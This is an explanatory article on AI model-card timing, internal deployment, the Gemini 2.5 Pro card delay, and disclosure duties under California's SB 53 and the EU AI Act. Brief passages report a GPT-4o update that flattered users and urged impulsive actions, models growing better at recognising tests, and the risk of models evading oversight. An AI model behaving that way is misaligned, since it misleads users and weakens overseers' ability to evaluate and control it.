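# When AI documentation must be published: release timing and models used only inside the lab

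## What is documented, and what counts as release

A model card, or system card, is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence model describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it, where it falls short and what safeguards it has. Most large AI companies publish one for each major model, but it may appear before the public gets the model, on the same day or later. Several researchers argue that a developer should provide some documentation as soon as its own employees start using a model. Laws in California and the European Union also affect the timing. When a card is due depends partly on what "releasing" a model means, and developers use the word in more than one sense.

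### What a card contains and who reads it

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018, written for a January 2019 conference) proposed that a record of one or two pages accompany every released machine-learning model. The template included the model's intended uses, uses its makers advised against, the test data, results for different groups of people (by age, sex or skin type, for example) and caveats. Faults in commercial face recognition had come to light only after people harmed by them reported them, and the record was meant to let buyers see such weaknesses beforehand.

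Cards for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have outgrown that format. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview runs to some 245 pages. It covers the training data in outline, the decision about who should get the model, and tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or break into software. It also has a long "alignment assessment", a search for behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, followed by benchmark scores and a chapter of staff impressions. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, aims for something plainer and describes its cards on its *Model cards* page as "simple, structured overviews".

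Few ordinary users will read 245 pages, though Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. Businesses that build on a model have a more immediate interest. For instance, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed in September 2026 that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when it worked as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production. A firm about to let the model operate its computers would want to know that. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for a much narrower tool, an image classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. Online platforms had relied on a handful of opaque classifiers, and the paper argues that OpenAI's card gave them, for the first time,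 the information they need to use one as effectively as possible.

Researchers and regulators read cards as evidence, but cards have limits for this purpose. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, point out that companies often test different things, and that even when two report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings. The developer also decides what to include, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in an essay that Ball (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

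### Writing, submitting and publishing

People who argue about when documentation is due tend to conflate writing it, submitting it and publishing it. Writing a document means recording the developer's tests and conclusions. Submitting it means giving it to a regulator or other chosen readers, such as outside reviewers. Publishing it means putting it where anyone can read it.

Suppose a company finishes testing a model in March and writes up the results for the executives who will decide whether to launch it. In April it sends the write-up to a government office that must keep it confidential, so the public still has not seen it. In June the company launches the model and posts a shortened version of the write-up on its website. It could also have sent nothing to the government office, or published nothing and left that office as the only outside reader.

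A developer can publish documentation for a model without releasing the model generally. Anthropic published the card for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, although it had decided not to put the model on general sale. It also published a separate risk assessment with some passages redacted. Anthropic gave the redacted text to its technical employees and promised it to some external reviewers, and said it would ask the reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate.

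There are reasons to give regulators some information without publishing it, or before publishing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies describe their defences against malicious employees only in a confidential annex for regulators, because those employees could use a public description as a guide. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a developer could tell auditors and regulators immediately how an internal model relates to its public ones, and tell everyone else after a short delay. But if documentation goes only to regulators, users, customers and independent researchers get nothing they can check, and they are most of the readers for whom Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card.

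### The stages of a model's life

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of an AI system into stages that overlap in practice. Who the model can affect, and who can see what it does, changes from one stage to the next.

Developers first train the model on enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, then refine it in a phase called post-training. At this point, hardly anyone uses the model except engineers and the paid workers who rate its answers, and only the developer can observe it. Anthropic saves "snapshots" of a model during training and also keeps a "helpful only" version without safeguards.

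Testing begins before training ends because developers alternate between adjusting the model and measuring the result. Anthropic, for example, ran its automated tests for weapons risks on several snapshots of Mythos Preview. Much of the material for a card therefore exists before the final model does. At that stage, the people observing the model are mostly the developer's own staff.

Exposure rises sharply when staff start to use a model for their own work, even before it is released. The model may now write the company's code, run experiments and access the systems that store other models. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour alignment review before internal use, which it had never done before, to gain assurance that the model would not damage internal infrastructure. It opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks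 later. Delaney and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release. For GPT-5, they cite three weeks of pre-launch testing by METR, an independent evaluation group, and add that staff may have had the model for longer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that during such periods, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

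The developer picks a small number of outside testers, who are the first people beyond the company and its contractors to see the model at work. For Mythos Preview, they included government organisations, which examined risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

In a preview for chosen customers, the model starts doing real work on other people's systems. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to examine their own software and, by June 2026, had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Millions of people depend on that software but, unlike the partners, can't judge the model for themselves.

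General release lets everyone use the model and observe it. Kwon and Casper list user reports, analysis by researchers, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors as sources of information that appear at this point, whether or not the company cooperates.

Developers also update models after release. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, within about a year of its launch. An update reaches many people at once, and outsiders trying to understand it may have only the card for the earlier version.

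### Release, preview and internal deployment

A developer releases a model, in the ordinary sense, when it makes the model available to people outside the company, whether everyone or selected customers. A preview is an early release that the developer labels experimental or limited, before it calls the model generally available. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the usual definition of internal deployment, which is making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same wording but add that the system must be doing useful work, which excludes a model still under construction.

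The word "deployment" covers both release and use only inside the lab, so a company can deploy a model without releasing it. California's "deploy" and the EU's "placing on the market" have their own legal definitions. Some common practices are hard to classify even under the ordinary meanings of these terms.

A free public preview is a release by the ordinary definition, even if the developer labels the model experimental, because the public meets the same behaviour whatever the label. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and the company notes in a footnote that it released that model "as an experimental model only". Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model at the centre of the dispute over late cards, also began with an experimental label. The company has a point when it says that an experimental model may soon change, which would leave the card out of date. The open issue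 is whether the label gives the developer extra time to publish a card.

Access for a few dozen partner firms is harder to classify, and Anthropic's own wording varies. In the Mythos Preview card, the company writes that it "decided to release the model to a small number of partners", but in a footnote two pages later it writes that "the model has not been released". Both statements make sense if "release" means any outside access in the first and general sale in the second. The group has also grown, and no particular number of partners turns selective access into public access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners had the model in April, and in June the company began adding about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries.

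A later model complicates the definition of release in another way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations. Mythos 5.1 has looser restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. But any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use its capabilities indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws.

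Updates make it unclear what counts as a new model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o in ChatGPT with a version that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had expected a subtle change and so "didn't proactively announce it", and that it described its safety testing in public cards for "big new launches". The model kept its name and there was no launch to prompt a card, but new training had changed how it behaved. A card might not have helped much, because OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty, and so had no result to report. Some of its expert testers had felt, however, that something was slightly off.

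OpenAI has since documented smaller steps. It presented GPT-5.2 in December 2025 through an *Update to GPT-5 System Card*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety document for an October update to two existing models, has its own sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), hallucinations and deception. It is still unclear how small a change must be to need no document. In April 2025, OpenAI's first repair was to rewrite the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which changed the model's behaviour without any retraining.

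Some versions of a model never reach customers. According to Kwon and Casper, frontier companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. Anthropic used one in its biological tests of Mythos Preview, partly because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Such a version may be nearly identical to a model already on sale, so it is hard to say whether the public model's card covers it. Delaney and colleagues count it as internal use if it has fewer safety filters, wider access or greater capabilities than the public version. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can buy the same model. They object to the Apollo definition because the word "exclusively" leaves such models out.

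The ordinary definitions fit least well when an unreleased model helps to build a public one. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". One researcher in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models to themselves and distil them into the cheaper models that they sell. Of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the matter, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public deployment. These are the expectations of a small group, but Anthropic already lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data for Mythos Preview, without naming those models in that passage. A teacher that no outsider uses is unreleased by the ordinary definition, but its outputs shape a product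 that many people use, and a flaw in the teacher could reach them through the student.

When people outside the company get a model, whatever the release is called and however many people get it, the dispute is over whether the card must be published before the release or may follow it. If a model is used only inside the company, there may never be a release to set the date, so the question is whether internal deployment calls for a card at all.

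## Must the card come before the public release?

The dispute over late cards peaked in spring 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, and took three weeks to publish a card for it. Critics accused the company of breaking promises to governments, which Google denied. Those promises are vaguer about dates than the critics suggested.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched the model on 25 March 2025 with the word "Experimental" in its name. According to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), it was immediately available to developers in Google AI Studio and to Gemini Advanced subscribers. By 3 April Google had also opened it to its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

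Google published the documentation in three instalments. The first card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, with only a brief section on safety tests. A 17-page version followed on 28 April (day 34), with results for specific dangers such as hacking. A longer technical report accompanied the finished product on 17 June (day 84). Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, dates that report to late June, but Google's 17 June announcement, *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, already linked to it.

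Critics objected to the delay and then to the card. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card's first version "meager", as Kahn and Nolan reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025). He offered two possible explanations: Google had not finished its safety tests, or it had a new policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model.

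Sixty UK parliamentarians had signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) when the campaign group published it on 29 August. They asked Google DeepMind, which Hassabis heads, to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for future safety reports, and to say which outside bodies test each model and when.

Google's first answer, given by a spokesperson on 2 April, was that it had tested the model before releasing it and that the documentation was "forthcoming", as Nolan and Kahn reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (2025). The statement mentioned "development" and "assurance" evaluations, but Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists tests for the most dangerous capabilities separately from both. Google also writes there that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that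 2.5 was unlikely to reach any "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. When Google tested 2.5, the model stayed below those levels but reached an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google's wording does not make clear whether it knew this on 25 March, and the public learned of it weeks later.

In August, Google's spokesperson told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines frontier models, was among those that had checked the company's models. But Google also told TIME that the institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release, so the institute's findings could not have influenced the launch.

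The second answer was that the model was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who headed product for Gemini, said in April that Google used such launches to collect feedback in a limited way and would publish a card with the production version. The model did change between the March version and one from early May, with its score on a coding test rising from 70.4% to 75.6% and its score on a mathematics test falling from 86.7% to 83.0%. Such changes justify revising a card, as Google did on 9 May, but they are a weak reason for having no card. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, describe the finished product released in June as identical to the preview of 5 June.

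### What the companies had promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists voluntary commitments that Google and several other developers accepted in July 2023. They agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" if the model was more powerful overall than anything already on the market. Nolan and Kahn consider Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly covered. The commitment doesn't specify when the report must be published. The introduction describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes testing them and making the results public. This can naturally be read as calling for publication before launch, but the passage states a principle and is not one of the numbered commitments.

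Google and 15 other organisations made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets a deadline for one of them: companies are to assess a model's risks "before deploying that model or system". The companies also promise to be publicly transparent about how they do this, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details, and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part, but neither of these promises has a deadline. Even the promise to assess risks is looser than the parliamentarians made it sound when they summarised it as a promise of safety tests. A company could argue that it had assessed a new model's risks by testing the previous model and extrapolating from the results, which is roughly what Google described.

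So Google missed no stated deadline for the card. But the delay is harder to defend given the purpose of the promise. In the White House text, the companies acknowledge that users should understand the abilities and limits "of the AI systems they use or interact with", and for 22 days people were using Gemini 2.5 Pro without that information. A commitment to publish a report is worth very little to users if the report may come at any time. Google was also slow to explain outsiders' role in testing. It did not answer when journalists asked in April whether governments had tested the model, and the 28 April card mentioned external testers without naming them. Google named several of them to TIME in August.

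### Deep research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI also released deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes up what it finds, before publishing its card. The feature launched on 2 February 2025, and the *Deep research System Card* (2025) came out on 25 February. The gap is 23 days by OpenAI's own dates, although TIME puts it at 22.

The delay was about as long as Google's, but OpenAI limited access at first and told users what would trigger the card. Only Pro subscribers could use the model, with up to 100 queries a month. In a note added to *Introducing deep research* (2025) the day after launch, OpenAI wrote that it had finished its safety tests, rated the model "Medium" risk, and would publish a card when it widened access to the cheaper Plus plan. On 5 February it extended access to Pro users in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, still without a card. It did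 further testing before it published the card and opened access to Plus users on 25 February. Until then, users had little information beyond the note, even though "Medium" was the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules allowed a model to be released.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and did not plan to publish a card for it. The company said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. This fits the White House commitments, which cover only models beyond the existing frontier. But Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had shown some risks below the company's threshold for blocking release. Without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that threshold. A publication deadline doesn't help if the developer can decide that a model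 needs no card.

### Launches since then

Publishing the card on the day of release is now at least common among the leading American developers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the same date. Anthropic also released Claude Mythos Preview and its card on the same day in April. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had the worst record of the developers that TIME compared in 2025. It released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report by late August.

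| Model | Launch | First card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025, Pro subscribers | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None planned | No card |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | None by late August 2025 | Four weeks or more |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, selected partners | 7 April 2026 | None |
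| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |

Google's later record is harder to check because Google DeepMind's list of model cards shows when the company published *or updated* each one. The list gives 18 November 2025 for the Gemini 3 Pro card and 13 October 2026 for the Gemini 4 Argon card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it gives 27 June 2025, more than two months after the first version of that card appeared. If the list kept the original dates, as OpenAI does in the change log of the Astra card, outsiders could see whether a card was on time.

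### Arguments for publishing first, and the replies

People start relying on a model as soon as they have it, so a warning published three weeks later can't help them during those weeks. Developers reply that a preview limits the number of people exposed. That was a reasonable defence of deep research, which had capped queries and a small group of subscribers, but it doesn't apply to a preview that anyone can use for free. Businesses rely on previews too. When Google announced the finished Gemini 2.5 models, it said that Snap and SmartBear, among others, had already been using the latest versions in production for weeks. The need for a card depends on how many people can use the model and for what, neither of which can be inferred from the label "experimental".

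A second argument is that outsiders cannot check tests they have not seen. Publishing later does not make a model less safe if the company has tested it thoroughly and shown the results to a few trusted experts, but everyone else has only the company's word, and even a company acting in good faith can get its tests wrong. CDT, in comments on a 2025 draft report on AI policy for California, notes that flaws in such tests are common and often serious enough to undermine their conclusions. Its examples include a mathematics benchmark on which the research group Epoch AI got substantially different results for OpenAI's o3-mini than OpenAI had. CDT therefore wants developers to publish enough scientific detail for experts to repeat the tests, and considers a bare "low" or "medium" rating of limited value. A card published in advance lets experts criticise the methods, but to rerun the tests before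 launch they also need early access to the model.

CDT also argues that a publication requirement makes developers finish their tests, since few would want to admit publicly that they had skipped an important one to launch sooner. But some developers may respond by doing fewer tests or writing them up badly, because the card has to be ready by a fixed launch date. The Gemini case is poor evidence that more time produces a better card, at least at first, since critics found the version that took 22 days thin, and a fuller one followed 12 days later. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that developers can handle the problem by publishing an imperfect card on the first day and improving it soon after. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised its account of the alignment tests, explained which of them it had built after training, and said more about their limits.

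Publication after launch also comes too late to affect the decision to launch. However, some risks, like GPT-4o's flattery of its users, become clear only when people use the model. This problem may be growing. Joey KL argues on the forum LessWrong that frontier models have become much better at recognising tests, which makes the results less reassuring, and suggests gradual deployment or beta testing as an extra check. This is a good argument for releasing models in stages and updating the card with what each stage reveals, but not for withholding what the developer already knows. If anything, publishing a card at the start of a beta test would help testers know what to look for.

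Finally, waiting leaves users without a better tool and may let competitors get ahead. CDT itself acknowledges that a delayed launch loses more revenue as models become more capable, and that companies may see a public account of hazardous abilities as a risk to their reputation. How much weight this deserves depends on how much work remains. If Google had completed all its tests by 25 March, it needed only to write up the results, check them and remove anything dangerous to publish, which is not enough work to delay a launch for long. If important tests were still unfinished, the delay would have been much longer, but then Bankston's suspicion would have been correct.

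### How strict should the rule be?

The weakest rule would give developers a fixed time after release to publish the card, say 30 days. It would suit people who worry about rushed cards or think that early use reveals the most, and it would not delay any launch. Under a 30-day limit, Google's first card and OpenAI's card for deep research would both have been on time. Google's fuller version would have been four days late, and GPT-4.1 would have broken the rule altogether if it was covered. The parliamentarians' letter asks for little more than this, since a published timeline could allow for a delay, but their complaint that no safety report accompanied the launch supports a stricter rule.

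A same-day rule follows from the argument about reliance and from the wish to make developers finish their tests. California has since adopted one in SB 53, its law on frontier models, which requires developers to publish a report before or at the time of deployment. Same-day publication informs users, but it leaves outsiders no time to object before release. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published an overview disclosing that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that it had strengthened its safeguards accordingly. A security researcher who read the card and found those safeguards inadequate could have said so only once the model was in use.

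The arguments about outside checking and influencing the release decision support only the strictest rule, which is to publish the card some days before the release so that outside researchers have time to respond. CDT's case for an "advance window" into a model's effects also supports this rule. But it is the hardest rule on developers, because competitors would learn what was coming and every correction to the model in the final week would require a correction to the card. Notice alone may also achieve little if nobody outside the company has early access to the model or the power to postpone the launch.

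Staged release can provide some of the same notice with less burden on the developer. Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview on the day its partners got the model, but well ahead of any general release, so the public could read about the risks before most people could use the model. For an ordinary release, a same-day card seems a reasonable minimum, because it adds little work if the developer has really done its tests. Extra days of notice are easier to justify when a model crosses one of the developer's own danger thresholds, or when the developer lets anyone download the model and so cannot take it back.

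Each of these rules depends on a recognisable release. CDT observes that developers increasingly make frequent small updates that individually seem too minor to merit a card, though together they may change a model and its risks considerably. It suggests that developers should also revise their reports at regular intervals, even if they have launched nothing new.

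## What California and the EU require, and when

California requires a developer to publish a report on a frontier model by the day it makes the model available to outsiders. The developer must submit the EU's most detailed report at about the same time, but to a regulator, and the EU's rules on publication are much looser. For a model that only the developer's staff use, California provides for confidential summaries, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules apply.

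### California's public report

SB 53 requires publication when a developer "deploys" a model. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the AGORA archive's copy of the law, defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model doesn't count. Testing by an outside laboratory before launch therefore doesn't trigger the report, and neither does use by the company's own employees. A preview that people can use for their own purposes does trigger it, so a launch like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro would now need a report on the first day if the model was above the law's compute threshold.

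The developer must publish this transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their own frontier AI framework. A model card or system card that contains the required information meets the requirement.

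SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and in which the model gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A card could therefore comply without mentioning sycophancy, bias or hallucination. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

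A large developer that publishes late or incompletely, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue for it.

### California's rules on internal use

Since employees are not third parties, a company can use a model internally for years without publishing a transparency report. SB 53 deals with internal use in two other ways.

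California requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also cover how they review their risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The public can read this policy but not the results for a particular model, and the policy may cover little. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, applies to internal models only "in some cases" and only for risks from circumventing oversight, which looks narrower than the statute.

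The other is a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, which large developers must send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives the office in writing. Because the requirement covers "any assessment", a company that has made none seems to have nothing to summarise, although it may then be breaking its framework. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure when it amended the bill in September 2025. The reason given in the final text is that disclosing such information could threaten public safety.

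New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from 1 January 2027, has nearly identical rules on internal use. But Kwon and Casper note that it also requires large developers to register with the state and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

### What the EU requires

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most capable models and could affect the EU on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Most of the practical deadlines are in the voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025). Developers that don't sign it must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

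| Document | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Notification that a model meets the compute threshold | European Commission | Two weeks after the model meets it, or after the developer knows that it will |
| Safety and Security Framework, the company's policy on systemic risk | AI Office | Final approval within four weeks of notification and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market; to the AI Office within five business days of approval |
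| Model Report | AI Office | By the day the model goes on the market, with a possible delay of 15 business days |
| Model Documentation, a technical description | Businesses that build on the model; AI Office on request | Complete when the model goes on the market |

The Act sets a two-week notification deadline, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 52 Procedure*. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which incorporates amendments up to July 2026, gives the same deadline.

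Summaries of the Model Report deadline are less reliable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers must submit the report "prior to release". The Code requires them to write it before the model goes on the market, but they may send it on the day itself. The AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days later if it considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the detailed test results.

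Signatories must also keep the Model Report current. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its safety case, it must complete a new assessment and an updated report before the change goes on the market. For its most capable models, it must send the AI Office an update at least every six months, unless, for example, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

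Very little of this has to be public. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content. Under the *Code of Practice*, they publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the Code sets no date for this. A signatory could therefore release a model in Europe with no public card and still meet every deadline in the table. But a company that releases the same model in California still has to publish something there.

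The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. According to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission could start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, so as of December 2026 it can request information, demand access to models and order recalls. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Does the AI Act reach internal deployment?

Pistillo (2026) argues in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the Act probably covers most internal deployment, but calls the question open. The argument depends on the distinction between a model and a system, which is a model plus the software, tools and permissions that let it do something. A coding assistant with access to the company's servers is one example of a system.

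The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system "into service" in the EU, and its definition of that phrase includes supplying a system "for own use". A developer that gives staff in Dublin an internal coding assistant therefore seems to have put a system into service. But for general-purpose models, the Act mentions only placing on the market, which sounds like selling. Pistillo addresses this with Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. When a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the recital treats the model as placed on the market. Staff can do little with a model that isn't built into a system, so nearly every useful internal model would be covered.

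Pistillo adds that, under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on narrow, weaker models but not those built on the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risk.

The most direct objection comes from the same recital, under which the duties should not apply if a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A tool that tidies meeting notes would presumably be exempt. An AI agent that writes the training code for the company's next commercial model is harder to classify, since the company could argue that the agent isn't essential because its engineers would have managed without it. That argument weakens as the company relies more on the agent.

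Relying so heavily on Recital 97 is also a problem, because a court that found the words "placing on the market" clear by themselves could give it little weight. Pistillo cites case law that a recital may help to interpret a provision, but also argues, about a different recital, that it cannot override one. Pistillo's fallback is to read "placing on the market" as covering any supply in a business context, including use in the developer's own business. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support by listing use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But Pistillo concedes that the reading strains the natural meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

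Two exclusions for research could also take internal models out of the Act. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that are developed specifically for scientific research and development and used for nothing else. A laboratory might claim that this covers an AI system that does AI research. Pistillo thinks few such systems would qualify, because the Act separately mentions "product-oriented" research, which gets no such exemption. He distinguishes the two kinds of research by their scale and purpose, a test he borrows from the EU's chemicals law. Models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them under controlled conditions would be exempt, but a system that makes the company's chips run more efficiently would not.

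The comparison with chemicals is not very convincing on scale. Pistillo himself points out that the Large Hadron Collider is scientific despite its enormous size, and that EU data protection law counts privately funded and applied work as scientific research. Purpose is a better test, but a discovery about how models learn may start as pure science and become part of a product a few months later.

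Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as ending when staff start using the system for real work, because that is when it goes into service. A company could reply, often correctly, that its engineers are still testing the model while they work with it.

Pistillo's reading seems the better one for a widely used coding agent that helps build commercial models, but it is much weaker for a system that a few engineers use occasionally. It also requires some connection to the EU, such as staff there who use the system or its output, so a company that kept both outside the EU might not be covered at all.

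### Gaps in both regimes

Kwon and Casper largely accept this reading of the AI Act but find three gaps that could let internal models escape oversight in practice.

The scope of the rules is unclear. The main example is the word "extensively" in SB 53, which the law never defines. It could refer to the number of employees using a model, the hours of use, or how much the company depends on the results. A company can therefore decide when its internal use has grown enough to call for the review described in its framework. The duty to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services is unaffected, because it applies to internal use of any extent.

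Assessments also go out of date. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change counted as material under the company's own criteria. In California, quarterly summaries limit how long this can go unnoticed, if the company keeps to that schedule.

The most serious gap is that regulators have no independent way to know which internal models exist or what they can do. California's office receives summaries rather than test data, and SB 53 gives it no means of verifying them. In the EU, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly the high-level framework for internal models, because the Model Report is due only when a model is placed on the market. This is in tension with their view of Recital 97, since the report is also due for internal models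 if internal use counts as placing on the market. Either way, the AI Office can't pursue a missing report for a model it doesn't know exists. The early notification helps because it can reveal a model's existence long before release.

### One model under both laws

Suppose Larkfield, an invented American company with an office in Dublin, has revenue above $500 million and has signed the Code. Heron is its first model large enough to be covered by either law.

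**Compute thresholds.** On 4 January 2027 Larkfield approves a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations. Training passes the EU threshold on 1 February and California's on 1 March. Larkfield should notify the Commission by 18 January, two weeks after it knew the run would cross the EU threshold. Recital 112 of the Act supports the early date, because companies allocate computing power in advance and so can tell that a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it. If Larkfield notifies on 18 January, it must approve its EU framework by 15 February and give it to the AI Office within five business days, by 22 February at the latest. California requires no filing when a developer crosses its threshold. But Larkfield becomes a frontier developer when it starts training with the intention of exceeding 10^26 operations, and it must then have a public framework, with no grace period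 for newcomers.

On 3 May, Larkfield gives all employees, including those in Dublin, access to Heron as a coding agent. California does not require it to publish a report on the model for this use. If the use is "extensive", Larkfield should have carried out the review in its framework, and the April pilot with 50 engineers may already have been extensive. Any assessment of catastrophic risk goes into its next summary to the Office of Emergency Services, which might be due on 30 June if the schedule is quarterly. In the EU, the Model Report is due at the AI Office on 3 May under Pistillo's reading, but under the narrower reading nothing is due until Larkfield supplies the model to someone else.

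**Partner preview.** On 7 June, 20 companies, one of them German, start using Heron to find faults in their own software. Larkfield must publish its California transparency report by that day, unless it can show that the main purpose was to evaluate Heron. That would be difficult to show when the partners are doing real work, but many previews mix work and feedback, and the law has no rule for weighing the two. In the EU, supply to a business counts even if it is free, so the Model Report is now due on either reading. If the AI Office accepts a delay, Larkfield sends the interim report at once and the full one by 28 June. It must also have its Model Documentation ready for the German partner.

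**Public launch.** On 13 September, Heron becomes available to everyone. If Larkfield published its report in June and has not substantially modified the model since, California requires no new one. If Larkfield treated the preview as an evaluation, the report is due now. In the EU, the model is already on the market, but Larkfield must update the Model Report if the addition of millions of users undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

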